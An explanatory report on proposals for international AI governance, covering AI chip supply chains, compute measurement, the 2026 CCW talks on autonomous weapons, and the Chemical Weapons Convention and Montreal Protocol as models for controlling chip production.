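# International governance of AI chips and AI systems, and proposals for a Geneva-style AI convention

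## What is being proposed, and why AI chips come into it

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the rules that countries agree on for building and using AI systems, and the organisations that oversee those rules. Most AI law is national, but since 2023 governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups have proposed many common rules, and some of them want a binding treaty like the Geneva treaties on war. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a summary from the United Nations (UN) information centre for western Europe, reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres has also pressed governments to act.

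Some of these proposals concern application, or what AI may be used for. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new law on autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates and other experts asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Other proposals concern production, or who may make, buy or gather AI chips, the processors that do the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant as an illustration, is one of these.

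The choice between restricting application and restricting production affects who bears the burden and how anyone could check compliance. A rule on application doesn't restrict the chip trade, but someone has to find out what software is doing inside a weapon or a data centre. A rule on production covers physical objects that inspectors can count, but it also restricts harmless work because AI chips are dual-use: the same hardware can run a hospital's research model or support a weapons programme.

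### What "Geneva-style" can mean

In the strictest sense, a "Geneva-style AI convention" is a law-of-war treaty that forbids certain conduct in armed conflict whatever the other side does. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues for adding such a text to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

However, "Geneva" often refers only to the meeting place, which is a poor guide to the subject. The CCW's members meet there, but so did the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026, which covered far more than war. Discussions on autonomous weapons also spread from Geneva to New York during 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

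People also use the phrase loosely for any minimum standard that would apply to every country. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is one example. According to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, its backers wanted an international agreement by 2026 that would define which uses and behaviours of AI are forbidden, with strong enforcement. A single proposal can combine all these meanings. For example, the organisers of a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks scheduled its launch in Geneva for 6 July 2026, with the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation as a co-host. The announcement, ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), said there would be a discussion of lessons from humanitarian law, arms control, the protection of the ozone layer and the campaign against landmines.

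The term "Geneva AI convention" does not refer to any single text, and governments had signed no global AI treaty by December 2026. The closest to one is the AI convention of the Council of Europe. The Council is a regional human rights organisation, but countries outside Europe may also join the convention.

Two pages on the Expert Tech Desk website, dated a day apart in March 2026, give a different account, and both are false. *Global AI Safety Treaty Ratification* (2026) says that 68 nations, including the United States and India, have already brought a treaty into force, with an agency in Geneva. *2026 Global AI Regulation Treaty Summit* (2026) presents the treaty as breaking news from Geneva, places the agency in Vienna, and says the G20 has "ratified" a ban on autonomous weapons. The G20 is a forum of large economies and cannot ratify anything. UNRIC's timeline of UN work on AI, which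 runs to July 2026, lists a scientific panel and a dialogue but no treaty, and in November governments in Geneva were still arguing over whether to start negotiations on autonomous weapons.

### How companies make AI chips

The case for controlling production rests on how few companies can make an AI chip. In the first stage, design, engineers decide what the chip must do, model the circuit's logic, and use specialised software to convert the model into a physical blueprint. Grunewald and Phenicie write in *How AI Chips Are Made* that a leading design takes a year or longer, and that designers fit each chip to one factory's manufacturing process. Moving a design to another manufacturer therefore means redoing part of the work.

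Nvidia, an American company, dominates this step. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group updated in November 2026, the top five designers had between them delivered some 20 million AI chips by the last quarter of 2025. About one chip in two came from Nvidia, and Nvidia's chips supplied more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. Grunewald and Phenicie give a much higher figure, 80 to 95%, but theirs leaves out Google's chips, which Google rented to customers from its own data centres instead of selling. Those chips have since become harder to leave out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows Broadcom, Google's partner for them, doubling the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is a unit that counts chips of different speeds as multiples of one Nvidia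 H100, a leading chip from 2022.)

The next link is the lithography machine, which prints the blueprint onto silicon. A factory coats a thin silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask. It then develops the chemical, which leaves gaps, and etches away the material beneath them. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print with it.

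Fabrication repeats that cycle, with other treatments in between, over hundreds of steps until the wafer holds finished circuits. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It had 72.5% of all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of AI chips is higher, because that figure also covers chips for phones and many other products. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

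An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Most of it is made by SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (Park, 2026) reports that SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter was $8.7 billion and SK hynix's was $7.6 billion. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor in one package.

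Buyers then mount the packages in servers in data centres. Ownership is concentrated at this stage too. Epoch AI estimated from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Why so narrow a chain makes control conceivable

Unlike a trained AI model, which is a computer file, an EUV machine or a TSMC plant can't be copied in minutes. A handful of governments have authority over the companies at the supply chain's tightest bottlenecks: the Netherlands over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC, South Korea over most of the memory, and the United States over Nvidia and Micron. If those governments agreed on a rule, buyers elsewhere would have few other suppliers. Inspectors could also tell AI chips from the phone chips made in the same factories, since AI chips carry unusually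 large amounts of HBM and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

A limit on new chips would also begin to affect the most advanced AI work within a few years, even if it did not cover existing chips. The computing power that AI chip sales add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so the chips already in place soon make up a small part of the total. Epoch AI also found that leading chips stop being used to train frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) a median of 3.9 years after release.

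Controlling AI chips would still be difficult. Huawei builds its own AI chips in China through a separate manufacturing chain, although Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips past American export rules. Developers also keep getting more out of less hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matched the far larger Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This trend looks like the biggest long-term problem for production rules, because a limit on chips becomes less effective as fewer are needed for a given ability.

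Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes for itself. Using an older measure that covers only large clusters of chips, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025.

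The cluster figures are less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the underlying data covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity in March 2025, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Smuggling makes any estimate for China even less certain. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, smugglers had brought China somewhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the group's middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. It is safe to assume American dominance on any of these figures, but China's exact share is uncertain.

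### How to measure compute

"Compute" is the usual word for the amount of calculation available or used. For a training run, four quantities multiplied together give the total:

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Speed is measured in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip reaches, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation for ten days (864,000 seconds), and each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The total is 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 864,000, or about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

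With 2,000 chips the company would reach the same total in five days, and with 100 chips it would take 100 days. A cap on the number of chips in one place therefore slows a training run without preventing it, which is one reason some draft treaties also limit the total compute used in a run. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited by Grunewald and Phenicie, about 40% of the growth in training compute came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips.

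A legal limit in FLOP means little unless the rule also specifies the precision of the arithmetic. Halving the precision, say from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second.

### Legal forms, and who gets to decide

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, known as its states parties. Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it. Governments then sign it to signal that they intend to join, and later ratify it, usually once their parliaments have approved. The treaty enters into force, and becomes binding on the countries that have ratified it, when the conditions in its text are met, typically a set number of ratifications. The CCW took from 1980 to 1983 to go through these stages.

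The CCW is also a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and institutions and leaves the details to additional treaties called protocols. It has five protocols, each on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A framework convention on AI would let governments agree on institutions now and add rules as the technology changes, but the risk is that they might never adopt the protocols.

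Soft law consists of declarations, principles and guidelines that governments agree on without being legally bound. It can cover many countries. In 2021 all 193 countries then in UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI. Technical standards are narrower specifications that engineers follow when they build or test a product. Companies adopt them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that non-binding agreements will come first, because binding ones will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

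The CCW decides by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that it open negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the November 2026 meeting ended with no mandate for a treaty and with more talks until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations.

Under majority voting, supporters can adopt a text over objections, but they cannot make the objectors join. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no country that has such weapons has joined it. A large majority for a rule on autonomous weapons might still make those weapons less acceptable. For a rule on chip production, a majority without the United States, the Netherlands or South Korea would achieve very little. Taiwan is a separate problem because it is not a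 UN member and cannot join most UN treaties. These problems favour a small agreement among producers over a universal treaty, although a small agreement would leave most countries without a say.

Companies hold much of the knowledge that any of these arrangements would need, which is why so many proposals use the term "multi-stakeholder". In the Carnegie paper, this means that technology companies and civil society groups hold formal membership alongside governments. In practice, their role is usually smaller. Wyckoff (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that corporate leaders had seats at the AI summits of summer 2026. But Natorski (2025) followed UN and military AI meetings until mid-2025 and found in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide how to carry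 it out, even where the commitments are only soft law.

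## The Geneva treaties on weapons and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva treaties mostly restrict how armies use weapons in war, not how weapons are made. The oldest Geneva treaty on a type of weapon dates from 1925, so there is a long record of how well states follow such rules. Since 2014, governments have been discussing whether to write new rules for autonomous weapons.

### The 1925 ban on poison gas

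The Geneva Protocol of 1925 began as a US proposal, made at a conference on arms sales, to ban exports of poison gas. Countries with no chemical industry objected that an export ban would disarm them and leave the producers untouched, and the delegates adopted France's suggestion to ban the use of gas instead. Countries that can't make AI chips could raise the same objection to limits on chip sales.

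The Protocol is about a page long. It forbids its parties to use poison gas or germ weapons against one another in war, but they may still develop, make and store both. It has no inspectors or penalties. Many governments, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined with reservations that kept their right to use gas against countries outside the Protocol and against any enemy that used it first. This reduced the ban to a promise not to use these weapons first, and it gave armies a reason to keep stockpiles.

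Italy violated the Geneva Protocol in 1935, when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia. Iraq violated it in the 1980s by using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran. UN investigators confirmed the Iraqi attacks from samples and patients' injuries, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. The European armies of the Second World War held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably explains more of that restraint than the Protocol does. Governments took until 1993 to agree on a treaty that also bans possessing chemical weapons.

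A ban on using autonomous weapons would be harder to police than the ban on gas. Gas leaves residues and injuries that a doctor can recognise. A drone that selected its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered, because the only difference between them may be a software setting.

### The 1949 Conventions

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. They do not deal with particular weapons. They have 196 states parties, including every member of the UN. A country's duties under the conventions don't depend on how the enemy behaves, so it must treat its prisoners decently even if the other side is killing the prisoners it holds.

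The Conventions are enforced mainly through national courts. They list "grave breaches", such as wilful killing, torture and hostage-taking. Each party must make these acts crimes, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them to a country that will. Prosecutions are rare compared with the number of breaches, because governments seldom try their own soldiers or catch those of other countries. The ICRC also has a right to visit prisoners of war and speak to them without witnesses. It normally reports its findings to the detaining government in confidence, which helps it keep its access.

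The word "wilful" is hard to apply to AI. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds argued in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. Her argument covers a commander who knowingly sends out a system that can't tell soldiers from civilians, but it is harder to apply when a system that passed all its tests mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The country responsible may owe compensation, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended the deaths.

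Additional Protocol I, added to the Conventions in 1977, comes closer to controlling production. Its Article 36 requires a country that is developing or buying a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. More than 170 countries are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, although its armed forces review new weapons under their own rules. Governments do these reviews themselves and don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

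### The CCW and its consensus rule

The bans on particular weapons are in the protocols of the CCW, the framework convention of 1980. A country that joins must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts. The fourth protocol, agreed in 1995, is the most encouraging precedent for AI because it banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had fielded them on a large scale. However, it bans only their use and transfer, so a country may still develop them, and the CCW has no inspectors to check compliance.

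When the members decide something by consensus, the chair proposes a text, asks whether any delegation objects, and adopts it without a vote if none does. An opponent can therefore keep objecting, without persuading anyone, until the text is weak enough to accept. The supporters must then decide whether a weak text is better than none.

A government can decline to join a protocol, but it has reason to block one that it expects to affect its country anyway, for example because allies would refuse to host the weapon or customers would stop buying it. The effort Russia and the United States have put into the talks on autonomous weapons suggests that they take this possibility seriously.

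### From expert meetings to a "set of elements"

After two years of informal meetings, the CCW's members set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016. The group has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the members told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording lets delegations draft rules without first agreeing whether the rules would be binding.

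The group then met formally for 30 days over three years. It worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows that by December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed to describe the weapons in much the same terms as the usual definition.

Support for a treaty grew over the same period. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them members of the CCW.

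The group adopted its set of elements on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch summarised them, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons and confirm that the law of war applies to them. They call for control and human judgment in using the weapons, and for measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. They also cover responsibility when something goes wrong.

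Negotiators cut a good deal from the text on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) summarised a Washington Post investigation, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, which found that American and Russian diplomats had pushed to remove several safeguards. These required the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and a human to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and the smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

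Delegates at the preparatory meeting disagreed about the text that remained. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. The American delegate praised the passages on control and human judgment as "critical advances in our collective thinking". Italy's delegate noted that people can exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly". That wording seems to allow a weapon whose operators approve a general task but never see the individual target.

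Domestic policy may partly explain the American position. Tan also reported that President Trump had ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in June. The existing version, from 2023, contains several requirements similar to the ones deleted in Geneva, so the United States had good reason not to commit to them in an international text while it was reconsidering its own rules.

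### The decision of November 2026

In October the seven countries that wanted negotiations in 2027 submitted a timetable of 25 days of talks in three sessions, with a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting that year. According to Løvold, their proposal named no weapon to ban and took September's elements as its starting point. The ICRC (2026) was more specific in a working paper, calling for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others.

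The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc reported that delegates continued informally to get around Russia's veto. Russia had argued in September that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that each country should choose how to keep humans in control. It also argued that such weapons could make war less harmful.

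The United States was open to further talks but wanted the outcome to be optional. In September it asked for more meeting time, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how countries apply the law, and in November it proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. In September, China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

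The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

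Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that, under the compromise, governments will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Thöni said that the next two years should settle which weapons the law of war forbids and which it only regulates. The group now has to draft an instrument rather than only continue talks, but any one country can still stop the result from binding anyone.

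Armies may already be using autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' claims that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts. NPR more cautiously reported that semi-autonomous drones, which humans still control remotely, are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

### Should supporters leave the consensus forum?

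The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, wants the countries that favour a treaty to negotiate one elsewhere. Its chair, Max Tegmark, argued in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that the consensus rule had overridden the majority and produced an "empty agreement".

There are two precedents for negotiating a weapons ban outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but didn't ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and that treaty was ready by 2008. Both treaties ban production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use, while the 1925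 Geneva Protocol bans only use. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

The usual reply is that the main military powers would stay out, just as the United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out of both of those treaties. At September's preparatory meeting, India, South Korea and Japan all defended the CCW by pointing out that the major powers take part in it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, and campaigners would need countries like it to make a treaty outside the CCW work, but it also warned against moving the talks.

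Supporters probably have enough votes to adopt a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the November conference that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and Løvold cites a broader count of 130 that have signalled support for a treaty. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, would be an obvious place to start. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more consultations on autonomous weapons.

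An autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers would most likely reduce the number of countries that make, buy or host these weapons, but it would do little about the largest arsenals. The older weapons treaties had some effect on countries outside them. For decades, the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines. But the effect weakened under pressure. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Armies expect far more from autonomous weapons than they did from mines, so countries would be more tempted to stay out of a treaty or leave it.

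Panama raised the possibility of a middle route under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. No single country could prevent the meeting, but opponents could still insist on consensus once it began.

### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

The CCW talks don't cover most military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence, suggesting targets to human officers and planning supplies. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on these uses, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produces only soft law.

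The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the declarations issued at international summits on military AI. About 60 countries, including both of them, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The two have a separate understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly took up military AI as a subject of its own in December 2024. A year later it called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026, which were not treaty negotiations.

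REAIM's decline weakens the case for beginning with voluntary principles. The United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration, which suggests that fear of being legally bound is not the only obstacle.

### How far the analogy goes

A ban on using certain AI weapons would not require controls on AI chips, and such controls would do little to help enforce it. A drone can run its targeting software on a small, cheap processor of a kind found in many civilian products, so counting the chips in data centres would not reveal it. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even build.

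The law of war also covers only a small part of what worries people about AI. It applies in armed conflict, so it would not cover a company that trains a dangerous model in peacetime, a criminal who uses one to attack a hospital's computers, or a laboratory that accidentally loses control of a system. The Article 36 review applies during development, but only to weapons, so a general-purpose model might not be reviewed until an army decided to put it in one.

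Some of the treaties' mechanisms would transfer to AI better than their bans. The 1949 Conventions show that nearly every country will accept a minimum standard that doesn't depend on its rivals' behaviour, at least where the standard places little burden on its army. The Conventions' duty to prosecute or hand over suspects could apply to people who deliberately misuse AI, wherever they are. The ICRC's prison visits suggest a way to inspect companies that guard their trade secrets. A treaty would give a neutral body access, and that body would report in confidence to those who can fix the problem. Because the reports would be confidential, however, rival governments would learn little from such visits about whether the others were keeping their word.

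## Treaties that control an industry's output: chemicals and ozone

A treaty on AI chips would have to send inspectors into private factories or limit what companies sell. The Geneva weapons treaties do neither, but two other agreements are closer precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 lets civilian chemical plants keep operating but has inspectors check that they are not supplying weapons programmes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

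In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas warn that many proposals for new AI institutions rely on light analogies with existing ones and leave out the details of treaty design. The details of these two treaties show which of their parts would work for chips.

### A ban defined by purpose

Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in Geneva over two decades, and it entered into force in April 1997. Unlike the 1925 Geneva Protocol, it bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It has 193 states parties, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects for compliance.

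The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and policing. A list of forbidden chemicals would not have been enough, because many poisons have ordinary uses and chemists keep inventing new ones.

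Chlorine, for example, is on none of the CWC's lists, and water companies disinfect with it, but a barrel of it dropped from a helicopter is a chemical weapon. The rule also covers new chemicals. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, were illegal as weapons before the parties added them to the lists in 2019.

A similar rule for chips would spare negotiators from rewriting a list whenever Nvidia released a new product. However, the test of quantity would work badly. A firm with several tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient has to explain why it needs so much, but a company with 100,000 AI chips can truthfully say that it runs a chatbot, and could use the same chips to train a forbidden model the following week.

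### Schedules, thresholds and declarations

Inspectors can't watch every chemical plant, so the CWC sets priorities with three lists, called schedules, and a fourth category for other organic chemicals.

| Category | Example | Plants must declare above | Inspections possible above | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no use except as weapons | Sarin | 100 g a year | 100 g a year | 24 hours |
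| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and mustard gas ingredient | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

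The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. This costs industry very little, because the most dangerous chemicals have the smallest civilian market. But the AI chips best suited to training a dangerous model are the ones ordinary customers want most, so a "Schedule 1" for chips would cover the core of Nvidia's business.

Each government collects figures from its companies and sends them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. It also sends a forecast for Schedule 2 and 3 plants 60 days before the next year begins. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires Schedule 2 declarations to include the plant's owner, address and production capacity, the amounts it made, used and traded, and the purpose of each chemical. A declaration for a data centre could follow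 the same form, with the number and type of chips instead of tonnage.

Declarations can be late or inconsistent even when nobody is cheating. The OPCW (2026) counted 66 countries that had activities to report and met the March 2026 deadline, compared with 69 the year before. Importing and exporting countries also declared quantities that didn't match. According to World Trade Organization guidance, the parties had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant until 2008, when they adopted a definition based on physical movement. Chip declarations would probably have the same problem, because a processor may pass through three or four countries before it reaches a data centre.

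### Routine and challenge inspections

The OPCW chooses plants for routine inspection so that companies cannot predict the date. At a Schedule 2 plant, a team of usually two to four inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours. Company staff first explain what the plant does. The inspectors then walk the chemicals' route from the storage tanks through the pipes to the reaction vessels and the waste treatment. They compare the company's records with its declaration and may take samples to look for undeclared chemicals.

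Host government officials go with the inspectors and help the company protect its secrets. After the first visit, the government and the OPCW normally sign a "facility agreement" that sets out how later inspections will run. A Schedule 2 plant can receive at most two routine inspections a year, but the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* puts the average in Britain at one every three to four years.

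The OPCW planned 200 inspections of civilian industry in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. Several thousand plants are eligible, so most go uninspected in a given year. Infrequent inspections can still deter cheating, but only if a plant needs a long time to hide the evidence. Chemical residues stay in pipes and soil for years, whereas a data centre operator could delete a forbidden model during the 48 hours' notice before an inspection.

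The CWC has a stronger tool for suspicious sites, the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory, including at places that the country never declared. The accused government gets 12 hours' notice and can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. A country's allies therefore can't easily protect it, unlike in the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision.

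However, no government has ever asked for a challenge inspection, according to the UK government's guide. A government that asks for one might have to reveal secret intelligence, invites a counter-accusation, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The United States and China would have the same reasons not to request inspections under a chip treaty. If a rule triggered inspections automatically, for instance when a shipment of chips went missing, one government would not need to accuse another.

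### How the chemical industry helped to write the rules

Chemical companies worried that foreign inspectors would steal their recipes and interrupt production. During the 1980s, trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan began advising the negotiators in Geneva. In 1989 Australia brought governments and companies together at a conference in Canberra, where industry representatives publicly supported a ban. Several governments also held trial inspections at working factories and learned what an inspector needed to see and how long an inspection took.

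The companies' influence is visible in the limits on how long inspectors can stay, the facility agreements and the strict rules on confidential information. The UK government says it also held "intensive consultations" with British industry before the treaty took effect.

Chemical companies had good reasons to help with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Iraq had bought ingredients for its poison gas from Western firms, which embarrassed the whole industry, and few companies earned much from the chemicals under the strictest controls. Companies would also have lost customers if their countries had stayed outside the treaty. In 1997 the main American trade association urged the Senate to approve the CWC and estimated that the industry could otherwise lose $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it entered into force.

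Chip companies would have the same interest in shaping inspections, and they know far more than governments about how their products work. They would have less reason to support the treaty itself if it limited sales of their main product.

### What the CWC achieved, and what happened in Syria

The members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all of them. The United States was the last to finish destroying its share, in July 2023. Only Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the treaty, while Israel has signed but not ratified it. The treaty has worked much better than the 1925 Protocol.

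The Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failure was in Syria. Syria joined in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up the chemicals it had declared, and inspectors verified the destruction of 27 production facilities. Yet the Syrian air force kept dropping chemical weapons, including in three attacks in March 2017.

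The OPCW's director-general reported in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that staff had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014 and had resolved only seven. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes as the first sanction of its kind on any member. Bashar al-Assad's government still did not correct its declaration.

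The hidden programme came to light after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these, found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July. In August its inspectors verified that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

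Routine inspections can therefore check what a country declares, but they are poor at finding what it hides. Syria could buy ordinary chemicals from many suppliers and make its weapons at home. A chip treaty would have an advantage because inspectors could start with TSMC's production records and ask where each chip went, without relying on the buyer's declaration.

### How the Montreal Protocol counts

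Governments began to protect the ozone layer with the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework treaty that promoted research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

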